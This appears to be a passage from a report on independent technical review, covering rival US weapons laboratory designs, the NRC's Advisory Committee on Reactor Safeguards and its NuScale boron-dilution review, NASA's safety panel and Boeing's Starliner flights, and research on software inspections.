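The committee therefore proposed a new competition perhaps every five years, in which teams would design, build and test a prototype without a nuclear explosion. The prototype would never enter the stockpile. A few dozen laboratory staff would take part, and the committee expected the extra cost to be modest because existing research budgets already paid for similar work. It acknowledged that critics might see the plan as preparing for new weapons and causing a new arms race. A prototype can show whether a design is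 practical to manufacture, but without a nuclear test, designers can't get the feedback on nuclear performance that their predecessors had.

### Rivalry, duplication and shared tools

Competition can damage the trust that reviewers depend on. In a design study for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, teams from the two laboratories criticized each other's designs at a large meeting attended by officials from NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism improved both designs. But the teams had no chance to answer each other's objections privately first, and the public contest left lasting resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of NNSA. Congress then canceled the program before either team had built a prototype. The committee recommended that NNSA publish the requirements and selection criteria before future competitions, and let engineers respond to each other's criticisms before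 officials see the results.

The yearly assessment avoids this problem because its results go to one director and no funding decision depends on them. This makes the scientists more willing to share their methods. The drawback is that the process is secret, so outsiders cannot tell a friendly exchange from a lenient one.

Two laboratories also cost more than one. The committee thought the benefits of keeping independent capabilities were likely to outweigh the extra expense, but it did not estimate either. The largest saving it reported, more than $1 billion on a B61 refurbishment, came from Sandia review teams that looked for components to reuse, so it is weak evidence for the value of a second design laboratory.

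Sharing tools is a tempting way to save money. The National Academies reported that staff were moving between Los Alamos and Livermore, and that NNSA and others were encouraging the two laboratories to share codes and methods of analysis. Some observers feared that the laboratories would become less independent, since teams that use the same code can repeat the same error. Sharing test data is easier to defend, because nobody can repeat the old tests and each laboratory needs all the evidence. But a mistake in an old record could still mislead both.

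### More new designs, and less time

In 2015 the committee's main concern was that designers had too little new work, but they now have much more. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that NNSA is running seven warhead modernization programs at once. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, told Congress that it would no longer be only a "scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. According to his *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), the schedule includes a modified W87 warhead in the early 2030s and a new warhead, the W93, in the mid-2030s.

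NNSA also set up a Rapid Capabilities Team in 2025, which is meant to demonstrate new systems within two years and have them ready for the military two years later. Congress has authorized a program of design, prototyping and faster testing. This work should give designers some of the practice the committee wanted, but it will provide the check that comes from competition only if a second team also makes a design. Thorough review may also be hard to fit into the team's schedule, since the double assessment of the W76 alone spanned two years.

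As of April 2026, the U.S. Code still required that NNSA's plans give each laboratory full access to all weapons data so that it could take part in rigorous peer review.

In fall 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the order went to the Defense Department, although the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements did not clarify whether the order meant nuclear explosions. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reported that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and to use their own tests to catch up. An underground experiment that NNSA (2026) announced in September used chemical explosives to improve the detection of other countries' tests.

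JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, warns in *Plutonium Aging* (2026) that some statistical analyses of plutonium are difficult and risky, especially when they use historical data that weren't collected to identify particular effects. JASON wants the laboratories to document these analyses thoroughly and submit them to rigorous external peer review.

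## The expert committee that reviews US reactor designs

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews proposed civilian reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses nuclear plants. The committee has at most 15 members, who are experts serving part-time. It works mostly in public, unlike the two weapon laboratories, which review each other in secret. Like NASA's safety panel, it can publish its advice but cannot stop a project. The NRC's commissioners decide whether to grant a license.

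### How the committee reviews a reactor

Under section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act, the committee advises the commissioners on the hazards of existing and planned reactors and on proposed safety standards, as NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* explains. Section 182b requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant. Its reports must be public unless they contain classified material.

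The NRC's staff examine an application first and draft a safety evaluation. ACRS subcommittees question the staff and the applicant about particular subjects, sometimes before the draft is ready. The full committee then meets and sends the NRC a letter with its conclusions. If it recommends changes, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they won't. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement.

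The NRC staff mostly check whether a design complies with the regulations, while the committee starts from the main safety questions about the whole plant, according to the Columbia University report *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026). Meserve is a former NRC chairman, so the report draws on inside knowledge of the agency but may also be sympathetic to it.

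The committee reports directly to the commissioners, which protects it from the staff whose work it reviews. It is less independent of the commissioners, who appoint its members and control its budget. In fiscal year 2023 it cost $5.4 million, and almost three-quarters of that paid for 23 full-time federal employees who support it. The members may work no more than 130 days a year and earned an average of $70,000.

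Public meetings let outsiders raise points that both reviews have missed. Over four recent fiscal years, 55% of the committee's meetings were fully open and another 38% were partly open. When the committee reviewed Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in the early 2000s, it considered an objection from an academic at Duke University and concluded that the company's figures were conservative enough.

In 2023 the committee reported that the NRC had adopted, or would adopt, about 85% of that year's recommendations in full and the rest in part. That is a high rate for an adviser without a veto, but the committee did the counting itself. The figure also weights all recommendations equally, so one to clarify a sentence in a report would count as much as one to redesign a cooling system.

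### Fermi 1 and the law of 1957

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up the committee's oldest predecessor, a group to assess reactor hazards. The physicist Edward Teller led it for six years and later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". In 1953 the AEC merged the group with a committee on reactor sites to form the ACRS. The AEC could keep the new committee's reports confidential, and Congress had not yet given it legal standing.

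In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The committee told the AEC there was too little information to be confident the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. It doubted the group could resolve the problems on its proposed schedule, and recommended more experiments with reactors of this type.

The AEC's chairman agreed to attend the groundbreaking before the agency had finished its review, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress's atomic energy committee about the ACRS's doubts. When committee members asked for the ACRS report, the AEC would hand it over only if they kept it confidential, and they refused. The governor of Michigan also asked for the report but did not get it. On August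 2, 1956, the AEC voted three to one to permit construction, with Murray voting against. The permit required the company to resolve the safety questions before it could get an operating license.

Senator Clinton Anderson then ordered a study of how the AEC licensed reactors. The AEC had argued that publishing the committee's reports would discourage frank advice. The congressional staff who wrote the study replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings just because the public could read them. In 1957 Congress made the ACRS a statutory body, required it to review reactor applications, and made its reports public. Nourbakhsh (2023), in a history of the committee, attributes the law partly to the Fermi 1 dispute. Congress relaxed the requirement in 1962, so the committee now reviews changes to existing licenses only when the commissioners ask.

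Congress gave the committee no veto but made its advice harder for officials to ignore quietly, because an applicant's opponents could now read it and use it at a public hearing.

After Fermi 1 reached full power, a problem with the flow of sodium melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped. The accident supports the committee's view that engineers knew too little about such reactors, but it doesn't show that the committee had foreseen this failure or that the reactor's other layers of protection were inadequate.

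### The boron problem in NuScale's reactor

The committee's review of NuScale Power's small reactor is a more recent and detailed example of what it can contribute. NuScale asked the NRC to certify the design in December 2016. Between 2016 and 2020, the committee discussed NuScale at 40 meetings and wrote 27 reports. It organized much of this work around problems that affected several chapters of the application. In a letter that the NRC later reprinted, the committee listed five such problems, including the emergency cooling system's valves and boron dilution.

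Boron absorbs neutrons, so engineers dissolve it in cooling water to limit the chain reaction. In an emergency, NuScale's reactor cools itself without pumps. Water boils off, and the steam passes into a surrounding steel vessel, where it condenses and flows back toward the core. Boron stays behind when water boils, so the returning water contains very little of it. This diluted water collects in the downcomer, the space around the central tube (the riser) that carries hot water up from the core. If it then surged into the core, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

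As an example with invented numbers, suppose the water starts with 1,000 parts per million of boron and the core needs at least 600 to stay shut down. If pure condensed water comes to make up half the water in the downcomer, the concentration there falls to 500. The plant still contains as much boron as before, so an engineer who checked only the total would miss the problem.

Before the committee asked about boron, NRC staff had asked NuScale how it moves once emergency cooling begins. *ECCS Setpoint and Riser Design Change Impact on NuScale's Response*, a letter from Rad to the NRC, lists the company's replies. NuScale first answered in September 2018 and replaced its answer twice in 2019. At later meetings, the committee drew attention to boron dilution in the downcomer. An NRC staff document records that NuScale wrote an internal report on the problem after those meetings, on February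 27, 2020.

NuScale then changed the conditions that trigger emergency cooling and added holes to the riser, so that water containing boron could mix with the diluted water outside. At an April meeting, committee member Jose March-Leuba objected that the solution needed ten valves to work without fail, according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. If each valve had a 99% chance of working and they failed independently, all ten would work only about 90% of the time. In June the committee told the NRC that it could not reach a final conclusion on safety while the problem was unresolved.

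By July 29, 2020, the committee had concluded that companies could build and run the reactor without undue risk to the public. It still asked to review several unfinished items later, including a way to recover safely after the boron was diluted (World Nuclear News, *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*). The staff acknowledged the request, but in October the committee wrote that it disagreed with their responses to three of its conclusions and recommendations about boron. It planned to return to the subject when someone applied to use the design. *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020) then set out recommendations for judging the added risk.

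That opportunity came after 2022, when NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version. According to the NRC, the company had added more holes and slots to the riser to mix the boron. The committee found that the changes resolved its concerns and recommended approval.

NuScale wrote its internal report after the committee's meetings and then altered the hardware. This sequence is good evidence that the committee's questions helped to change the design. The committee also kept the question open from one application to the next, whereas some NASA projects have closed a reviewer's request before the reviewer was satisfied.

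The case is weaker evidence of what would have happened without the committee. The staff had been asking about boron since at least 2018. One dissenting staff member was more alarmed than the committee and predicted in NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* that the reactor would probably suffer core damage in some emergencies even after the 2020 changes. The staff might have obtained the same improvements on their own, perhaps later, and nobody knows how likely the accident was.

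People also remember the NuScale case because the committee found something. Bowen and colleagues give older examples, such as a 1959 review that led the builders of a reactor at Piqua to accept a stronger containment system, and a 1964 review that changed how large reactors guard against the sudden ejection of a control rod. These examples make it less likely that NuScale was a fluke, but they are also successes. A fair measure would need a set of reviews chosen before anyone knew the results, with a record of what the staff had already found and what both groups missed.

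### What the reviews cost in time and money

Critics of the committee say it slows licensing. Bowen and colleagues measured the time between the staff's advanced draft and the committee's report for reactor applications since 2000.

| Application | Cases | From draft to committee's report | Share of total licensing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit, which approves a location | 6 | 2.4 months on average | 5.3% |
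| Combined license, to build and operate | 8 | 2.5 months on average | 2.9% |
| Construction permit | 2 | 3.1 and 1.4 months | 12.7% and 9.8% |

The figures leave out the work that the staff and applicants did to prepare for subcommittee meetings. The committee often held these meetings before the draft was ready, as many as 22 for one plant in Texas. But the staff need time to finish their evaluation even when the committee recommends nothing, so some of the months in the table might have been needed anyway.

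The percentages are also small partly because licensing was slow. Combined licenses took an average of 85 months, and applicants caused some of the delay. One utility, for example, changed its choice of reactor in 2010 and changed back in 2013. The same 2.5-month review would take up 14% of an 18-month process. However, the committee can review a familiar design faster. The two construction permits were for the same type of reactor, and the second review took less than half as long as the first.

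The committee recommended action in only one of the six site reviews. For the Grand Gulf site in Mississippi, it wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from transport accidents on the nearby river. The staff then obtained more analysis from the applicant. The review accounted for 16% to 24% of that site's licensing time. The other five reviews arguably changed little, though the committee could not have known beforehand which site would need more analysis.

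The committee's annual costs average $183,000 to $245,000 per report, counting both short technical reports and reviews of designs that took dozens of meetings. The figures exclude the time of NRC staff and applicants, which Bowen and colleagues think may cost as much as the committee itself, or more.

### The order to review less

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires. The order, as quoted in NRC's *730th Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, said the committee's reviews of permits and licenses should focus on issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy". The order could not remove the duty to review new reactors, because that duty comes from Congress.

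The committee has since narrowed its work. In a 2026 letter on a proposed overhaul of the NRC's regulations, the ACRS addressed only the novel aspects of five topics. It took the same approach to Long Mott, a proposed plant in Texas with four gas-cooled reactors. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), the committee examined the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" topics affecting safety and reported on October 16, 2026. The NRC staff finished evaluating the whole application that month.

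In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that writes this narrower role into its regulations. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh and committee chair Greg Halnon in support of the rule. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), from an investor newsletter, reports that the rule would end mandatory review of license renewals, affecting 85 expected applications. The committee would also need the commissioners' approval to start general safety studies of its own. The public can comment until December 17, and the rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections.

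Dropping reviews of routine renewals is the easiest of these changes to defend. The law does not require the committee to review them, and Bowen and colleagues also suggest reconsidering that requirement. After eight renewal reviews, the committee had already dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the main one, which cut the time that applicants and staff spent with it by two-thirds.

### Who should choose what the committee reviews

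The *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would go further than the executive order by changing the law. Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The committee could propose a review of an application but could begin one only at the commissioners' specific request. Where practicable, it would concentrate on reactor design issues that are new, matter for safety, and have not already come before it. Members would normally serve no more than two four-year terms. The committee's reports would remain public.

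A House subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on July 14. In early September the full Energy and Commerce Committee sent it to the House with five other nuclear bills (ExchangeMonitor, *Six nuclear bills advance out of the House Energy and Commerce*, 2026).

Supporters argue that Congress wrote the 1957 law for an agency with little expertise. Harshbarger's office, in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, contends that the NRC now has that expertise and that mandatory reviews could delay the committee's work on the new designs that need it most. Outside Congress, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) also proposed that the commissioners direct the committee toward new and safety-significant issues, and that the committee combine duplicate meetings. Longstreth and colleagues recommend a similar focus, though they favor narrow adjustments over sweeping change at the NRC.

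The argument based on the staff's expertise holds only if the staff stay. Representative Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the subcommittee's meeting that more than 400 career employees had left the NRC since January 2025, with safety teams among the most affected. Many of the new reactors also use sodium, helium or molten salt as a coolant, and US regulators have much less experience with these than with water.

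Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the executive order for a related reason. In Government Executive's *DOGE reorganization of nuclear regulator prompts concerns about the agency's continued focus*, he points out that the committee had added members and expertise to deal with new technologies, and would now have to shed members and limit what it looked at. His objection applies most strongly to the membership cuts, because a committee that concentrates on new designs needs a wide range of specialists even if it reviews fewer applications.

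Kathy Castor, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, accepts the narrower focus but opposes making the committee wait for the commissioners' request. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports that another Democrat, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, supported this objection by citing the NuScale cooling problem and corrosion in Kairos Power's Hermes 2 reactor, both of which the committee had identified independently. However, NRC staff were already asking NuScale about boron, and the committee recommended the Hermes 2 construction permit without asking for changes to the staff's evaluation, though it listed issues to settle before the reactor could operate.

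Bowen and colleagues make a stronger argument against leaving the choice to the commissioners. The commissioners have narrower technical knowledge than the committee, so they would probably rely on the NRC's staff, who may prefer that nobody examine their work. The commissioners are also more exposed to political pressure. Trump has fired one of them without giving a cause, and the Supreme Court has since ruled that presidents may remove the heads of independent agencies. The bill would also change the effect of the executive order, which limits the committee to a "minimum". If the law no longer required any reviews, that minimum could be close to nothing.

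Someone also has to recognize that an issue is new before referring it to the committee. Chemists have long known that boron stays behind when water boils. NuScale's problem came from how this effect worked in an unfamiliar cooling system, and its own engineers had not dealt with it. A commissioner reading a summary of the application could easily have considered boron a settled subject.

Congress has considered this choice before. In 1974 the AEC proposed that its commissioners decide which applications the committee should review, and a year later the newly created NRC proposed leaving the decision to the committee. Congress adopted neither plan. Bowen and colleagues favor the NRC's plan, which would let the committee skip a reactor it has already reviewed at another site but still examine anything that concerns it about the new one. The committee might choose to do more reviews than necessary,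 but based on figures for past reviews, an unnecessary one would usually add no more than about three months.

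## NASA's safety panel and the force of advice without a veto

Congress requires the reactor committee to examine every new commercial reactor. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has no set of designs it must review, and it spends much of its time on how the agency manages risk. Both bodies are advisory and cannot stop a project. The panel's role in Boeing's troubled Starliner program gives some idea of what advice can achieve.

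### The panel and its members

Congress created NASA's safety panel in 1968, after a fire in January 1967 killed three astronauts preparing for the first crewed Apollo flight. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, the panel reviews the safety studies and operations plans it receives. It also advises NASA's administrator and Congress on hazards, safety standards, and the management and culture that affect safety.

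Under NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the administrator appoints up to nine members for six-year terms, and no more than four may work for NASA. The members choose their own chair and meet about four times a year. In 2024 they included former astronauts, a former shuttle flight director and a former head of Pentagon procurement.

The panel has little managerial or financial independence by the tests in IEEE 1012. NASA's administrator picks the members, NASA funds the panel, and a NASA employee calls the meetings and approves the agendas. The budget is about $700,000 a year, including at most two full-time staff, and is far smaller than the reactor committee's. The panel's main protection is that it also reports to Congress.

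Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel do not normally carry out detailed technical analysis, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They visit NASA centers and contractors, question managers and sit in on meetings, so they depend heavily on what NASA and its contractors show them.

### The resignations of 2003

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. The accident investigators criticized NASA's safety panel for having little influence, and that September all nine of its members resigned. NASA then appointed new members.

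Congress changed the law in 2005. According to FindLaw's *51 U.S.C. § 31101*, the panel must send an annual report to Congress as well as to NASA. The first report under the new law had to evaluate NASA's management and safety culture. Until the shuttle retired, each report also had to assess whether NASA was following the accident investigators' recommendations. The panel already published yearly reports, so the law mainly gave Congress a formal right to receive them and made culture part of their subject, without giving the panel a veto.

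### How NASA answers recommendations

NASA usually replies to a recommendation in writing, and the panel decides whether the reply is good enough. In 2008, for example, the panel asked NASA to finish its accident reviews sooner. The panel was "extremely pleased" with NASA's plan (NASA, 2010) but asked for another briefing. Some of the work would not be finished until mid-2009, and members could not open some of the websites NASA had cited. NASA replied twice more in 2010 before the matter was closed.

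NASA's online table *Recommendations* lists 127 recommendations the panel made from 2008 to 2022, with 119 marked closed, six marked open and two given no status. One of the six open recommendations also appears elsewhere as closed. The panel made 26 recommendations in 2008 but no more than four in any year after 2014, when it turned to broader subjects.

The table has no category for rejected advice, so it can't show how often NASA refused. The panel can also close a recommendation before NASA has solved the problem. In 2012 the panel warned that NASA had no adequate plan for bringing down the International Space Station safely. It closed the recommendation in 2020 because an agreement seemed imminent, then issued a new one in 2022 because there was still no agreement. The panel closed the second recommendation after NASA hired SpaceX in June 2024 to build a deorbit vehicle, which is due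 to launch in 2029. The advice probably helped to keep the subject under discussion, but NASA took 12 years to sign a contract.

### Starliner's first test flight

In 2014 NASA gave Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion to develop Starliner, a capsule that would carry astronauts to the space station. Boeing first launched it, without a crew, on December 20, 2019. The capsule copied the time from its rocket before the final countdown had set the clock, so its timer was off by 11 hours. After separation, the software acted as if the capsule had already reached orbit. It fired the thrusters so much that too little fuel remained to reach the station.

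Boeing's engineers then searched the rest of the software and found a second fault the night before landing. Before reentry, the capsule separates from its service module, which then fires thrusters to move away. The software would have fired them wrongly, and the module could have struck the capsule. The engineers sent up a correction, and the capsule landed safely.

The public learned of this second fault more than six weeks later, from the panel. At a public meeting on February 6, 2020, panel member Paul Hill said the fault could have led to "catastrophic spacecraft failure", as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel* (2020). The panel wanted NASA to obtain separate assessments of the cause of the timer fault, Boeing's software testing, and Boeing's systems engineering before deciding whether Starliner was ready for another flight.

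NASA and Boeing held a hastily arranged press conference the next day, which SpacePolicyOnline described in *Boeing Software Errors Could Have Doomed Starliner's Uncrewed Test Flight*. NASA acknowledged that either fault could have destroyed the spacecraft. Doug Loverro, its head of human spaceflight, said, "Our NASA oversight was insufficient". NASA said it had stayed silent earlier because the investigation was unfinished. Boeing objected to the word "catastrophic" because the damage would have depended on how hard the two parts hit each other.

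The panel had not found the fault, and NASA and Boeing had already set up a joint review team. In March the team listed 61 corrective actions, including more realistic simulations of the whole flight. NASA classified the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004. It also promised to place staff alongside Boeing's programmers and to improve its own IV&V of the software. Boeing repeated the uncrewed flight in 2022.

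The panel had raised similar subjects before, but its recommendations did not prevent the failures of 2019. Its closed recommendations include one from 2012 on IV&V requirements and one from 2017 on systems engineering at the companies building crew capsules.

### The crewed flight of 2024

Starliner took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement, but it recovered and docked. NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days, but kept the capsule at the station during weeks of tests and brought it back without a crew in September. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

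Panel members observed flight readiness meetings and questioned NASA in separate sessions. In their report the following January, they praised the agency for requiring proof that a return with the crew would be safe, rather than requiring doubters to prove that it was dangerous. They also described a fault during the capsule's return that would have significantly increased the risk to anyone aboard.

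The same report describes a warning that had little effect. Before the flight, the panel had asked NASA's leaders whether decisions about risk might drift to contractors, and the leaders assured it that everyone understood their responsibilities. During the flight, however, Boeing ran a meeting to assess the thruster data, and a NASA board then asked for more analysis. The panel could not tell how the two groups were related, or how officials had come to waive a requirement that the crew module's thrusters tolerate failures, apparently without the data to justify the waiver.

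By December 2025 the panel was more critical. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports the panel's finding that uncertainty about the seriousness of Starliner's problems had spread through NASA's workforce. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former shuttle commander, said NASA should have made a formal declaration during the flight, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Safety Panel Says NASA Should Have Taken Starliner Incident More Seriously*.

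NASA released its own 311-page investigation on February 19, 2026, and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious class. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the cost was about $200 million, 100 times the threshold for that class. Administrator Jared Isaacman found the failures of leadership and decision-making more troubling than the hardware faults. He said that support for the program within NASA had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and had created a culture of mistrust.

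That is hard to reconcile with the panel's praise a year earlier. The two judgments partly concern different things, since the panel was praising the decision about the return, while the investigators went back to the start of the program. But the panel also wrote that a commitment to safety stood out through that whole decision. People who attend formal meetings can check that everyone gets a turn to speak without learning what the staff say to each other afterward.

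In September 2026, NASA and Boeing were aiming to fly Starliner without a crew in late December or January, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, NASA Eye Starliner Uncrewed Return To Flight In December* (2026). Astronauts will not fly in the capsule until 2028 because it needs further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

### What the panel changed

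The table compares what the panel did with the evidence that it made a difference.

| Event | The panel's part | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the second software fault, 2020 | Announced it at a public meeting | Strong: NASA and Boeing confirmed it the next day |
| Search for the causes, 2020 | Asked for a wider inquiry into Boeing's methods | Weak: the review team was already at work, and NASA had its own wider concerns |
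| Responsibility for risk, 2024 | Asked about it before launch | None: NASA gave assurances and the confusion arose anyway |
| Return of the empty capsule, 2024 | Observed meetings and asked questions | Unclear: NASA might have made the same choice without the panel |
| Classification as a mishap, 2026 | Criticized the lack of a formal declaration | Possible: the criticism came first, but NASA had already finished its investigation |

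The panel may also have affected when NASA released the investigation. Isaacman opened the press conference, which NASA had announced less than two hours earlier, by noting that the panel was about to brief Congress. Within a week, the panel recommended in its annual report that NASA require timely declarations of mishaps and close calls. NASA quoted Isaacman as welcoming the report and saying it added urgency to changes already under way.

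### What gives advice its weight

The panel had the clearest effect when it spoke publicly. Once Hill described the second fault in public, NASA and Boeing had to explain it, as officials must when the reactor committee publishes a critical letter. This works only if people can find out what the panel said. NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* includes a notice for a meeting in May 2026, but its latest minutes are from February 2024.

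When NASA replies to a recommendation, it puts its reasons on record, and the panel can test them. The panel's statute does not require NASA to reply, and there is now less public exchange between the two. NASA's table shows a dated answer from the panel for only one recommendation since 2016.

Reporting to Congress lets the panel raise problems that NASA can't solve alone. In 2020 the panel asked Congress to put one agency in charge of preventing collisions between civilian spacecraft. It closed this recommendation in 2024, after Congress funded an office in the Commerce Department to do the work. Congress can also question NASA's leaders about advice they have ignored, though the panel can't require it to.

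The panel's advice has little force without access to data. In 2024 the panel asked the right question about responsibility for risk and received an assurance. It would have learned more by asking for a written list of who could approve each waiver and comparing that list with recent decisions. Evaluators placed inside AI companies face the same problem if they can question managers but not check the records.

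### Whether reviewers should have a veto

One argument against giving the panel a veto is that responsibility should stay with the manager. If the panel had to approve every crewed launch, a manager with doubts could leave it to the panel to object, and treat the lack of an objection as proof of safety. On Starliner, it was already unclear whether NASA or Boeing was in charge of some decisions, and giving a third body the power to decide could have made this worse.

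Reviewers without a veto can also speak earlier and more freely. Hill could call the software fault potentially catastrophic while engineers were still arguing about what would have happened. If his words had automatically grounded the capsule, Boeing would have had a strong reason to contest them first, and he might have waited for firmer evidence. The chairs of some of NASA's review boards told the agency's auditors that even reviewers who only advise come under pressure, and a veto would give managers more reason to pressure them.

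The panel's nine members are also poorly equipped to decide whether a spacecraft should fly, because they work part-time and do no detailed analysis. To make that decision, they would need a much larger staff, and could then become as absorbed in the program as the managers they check.

The argument for a veto is that managers under pressure can ignore advice when it matters most. Isaacman described this danger well when he criticized NASA's support for Starliner. People who have spent years defending a program may be poor judges of whether a warning is serious enough to stop it. Publishing the warning is a weak remedy if the launch is tomorrow and the next annual report is months away.

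Yet it is hard to find a point in the Starliner story where a veto would clearly have helped. Nobody had noticed the software faults before the 2019 launch. In 2024 the panel accepted NASA's assurances, so it might well have approved the flight. NASA then made the cautious choice about the return on its own. A veto helps only when reviewers know of a danger in time and the manager disagrees with them.

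A veto also cannot make anyone build something. In 2019 the panel urged NASA to replace the station's spacesuits, which date from the early shuttle flights and are well past their design life. The company developing new suits for the station later withdrew from its contract. With a veto, the panel could have banned spacewalks, but astronauts might then have been unable to make urgent repairs.

NASA already gives some of this power to people outside its projects: the official who decides at each gate and the technical authorities to whom engineers can appeal. Full-time engineers with access to the test data are better placed to hold up a launch than a panel that meets four times a year, provided they are independent of the program.

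The panel's February 2020 proposal fell between advice and a veto. NASA's official would still have made the next decision on flight readiness, but would have had to consider the three assessments of Boeing's work first. NASA could also require an official who rejects the panel's advice to publish signed reasons before the launch. A manager could still go ahead with poor reasons, but others would have time to object.

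## Which flaws reviews find and which they miss

Most measurements of how often reviewers notice flaws come from software, because researchers can count the errors that reviewers find in a program and the ones that turn up later. For whole spacecraft, the most detailed evidence comes from investigations of failures.

### How a formal inspection works

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a method that IBM had been using for about three years. Four people inspect a design or a piece of code. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the inspection. The others are the designer, the coder who turns the design into a program, and a tester.

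The team first hears an overview of the design. Each member then studies the documents alone, using a checklist of common errors. At the meeting, one person, usually the coder, explains every piece of the logic in their own words while the others look for errors. When someone spots an error, the moderator records its type and severity, and the team moves on without discussing how to fix it. The designer or coder corrects the errors afterward, and the moderator checks that everything has been resolved. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

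In an inspection of the thruster software, the tester might ask what happens if a burn ends between two of the program's checks. The moderator records the problem as a major error, and nobody debates whether the program should check more often.

Fagan reports results from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later tests found another eight. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use found no more, so inspections had found 82% of the known errors. In a case from systems programming, the share was about two thirds. These percentages leave out undetected errors, and they come from the method's developer. Fagan's comparison with walkthroughs, which are less formal, is more informative. In equivalent later tests, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code that had gone through walkthroughs.

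### Whether the meeting adds much

Later studies contradict Fagan's belief that people find far more errors in the meeting than when they prepare alone. Watts Humphrey, another software engineer, estimated that teams first discover about 25% of defects at the meeting. Lawrence Votta found that the figure was only about 5% in design inspections at AT&T. Part of the disagreement may come from how people prepare. Fagan wanted reviewers to prepare mainly by understanding the design, but those who also look for defects as they read will leave fewer for the meeting.

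Adam Porter of the University of Maryland, working with Votta and others, ran a controlled experiment in which graduate students inspected requirements documents. Their meetings also uncovered few new defects, and these gains were offset by defects that a reviewer had noted alone but the group never reported. In another Maryland experiment, 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers found more defects when a second round of individual reading replaced the meeting.

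Inspections also take time. Researchers estimated that inspections lengthened development of one release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switching software from 60 weeks to 70. Still, the experiments used documents that one person could read and understand. They did not test situations like the design of a spacecraft, where the propulsion and software specialists each know only part of the design and may need to talk to each other to notice that two parts don't fit.

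How reviewers read also affects what they find. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated an earlier student experiment with professionals. Some reviewers read without a set method, some used a checklist, and others each followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault. For the thruster software, one reader might trace every time limit while another compares the units on both sides of every interface. The scenario readers found more faults, while the checklist readers did no better than those without a method. Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, also prefers systematic reading to ad hoc reading.

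The choice of reviewers seems to matter more than the format of the inspection. Porter, Votta and two colleagues analyzed why some code inspections found more defects than others. The size and function of the code and the people who reviewed it explained 50% of the variation, while the structure of the process explained only 3%. A board that wants to find more flaws should therefore focus first on choosing reviewers. It should also give them enough time, since faster inspections tend to find fewer defects.

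### Reviews and tests on jet engine controls

Rolls-Royce has compared reviews and tests of its jet engine control software. In *How Cost Effective is your V&V?*, Pickard and Nolan (2013) sorted software flaws by the step that found each one and the step that should have found it. They scored each step by the share it found of all the flaws it found or should have found.

| Step | Share of all flaws found | Share of checking cost | Effectiveness score |
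|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements validation | 36% | 12% | 58% |
| Design review | 12% | 11% | 48% |
| Code review | 12% | 4% | 67% |
| Component test | 1% | 19% | 100% |
| Software verification | 12% | 23% | 90% |
| System verification | 12% | 18% | 96% |
| Test rig | 5% | 12% | 95% |

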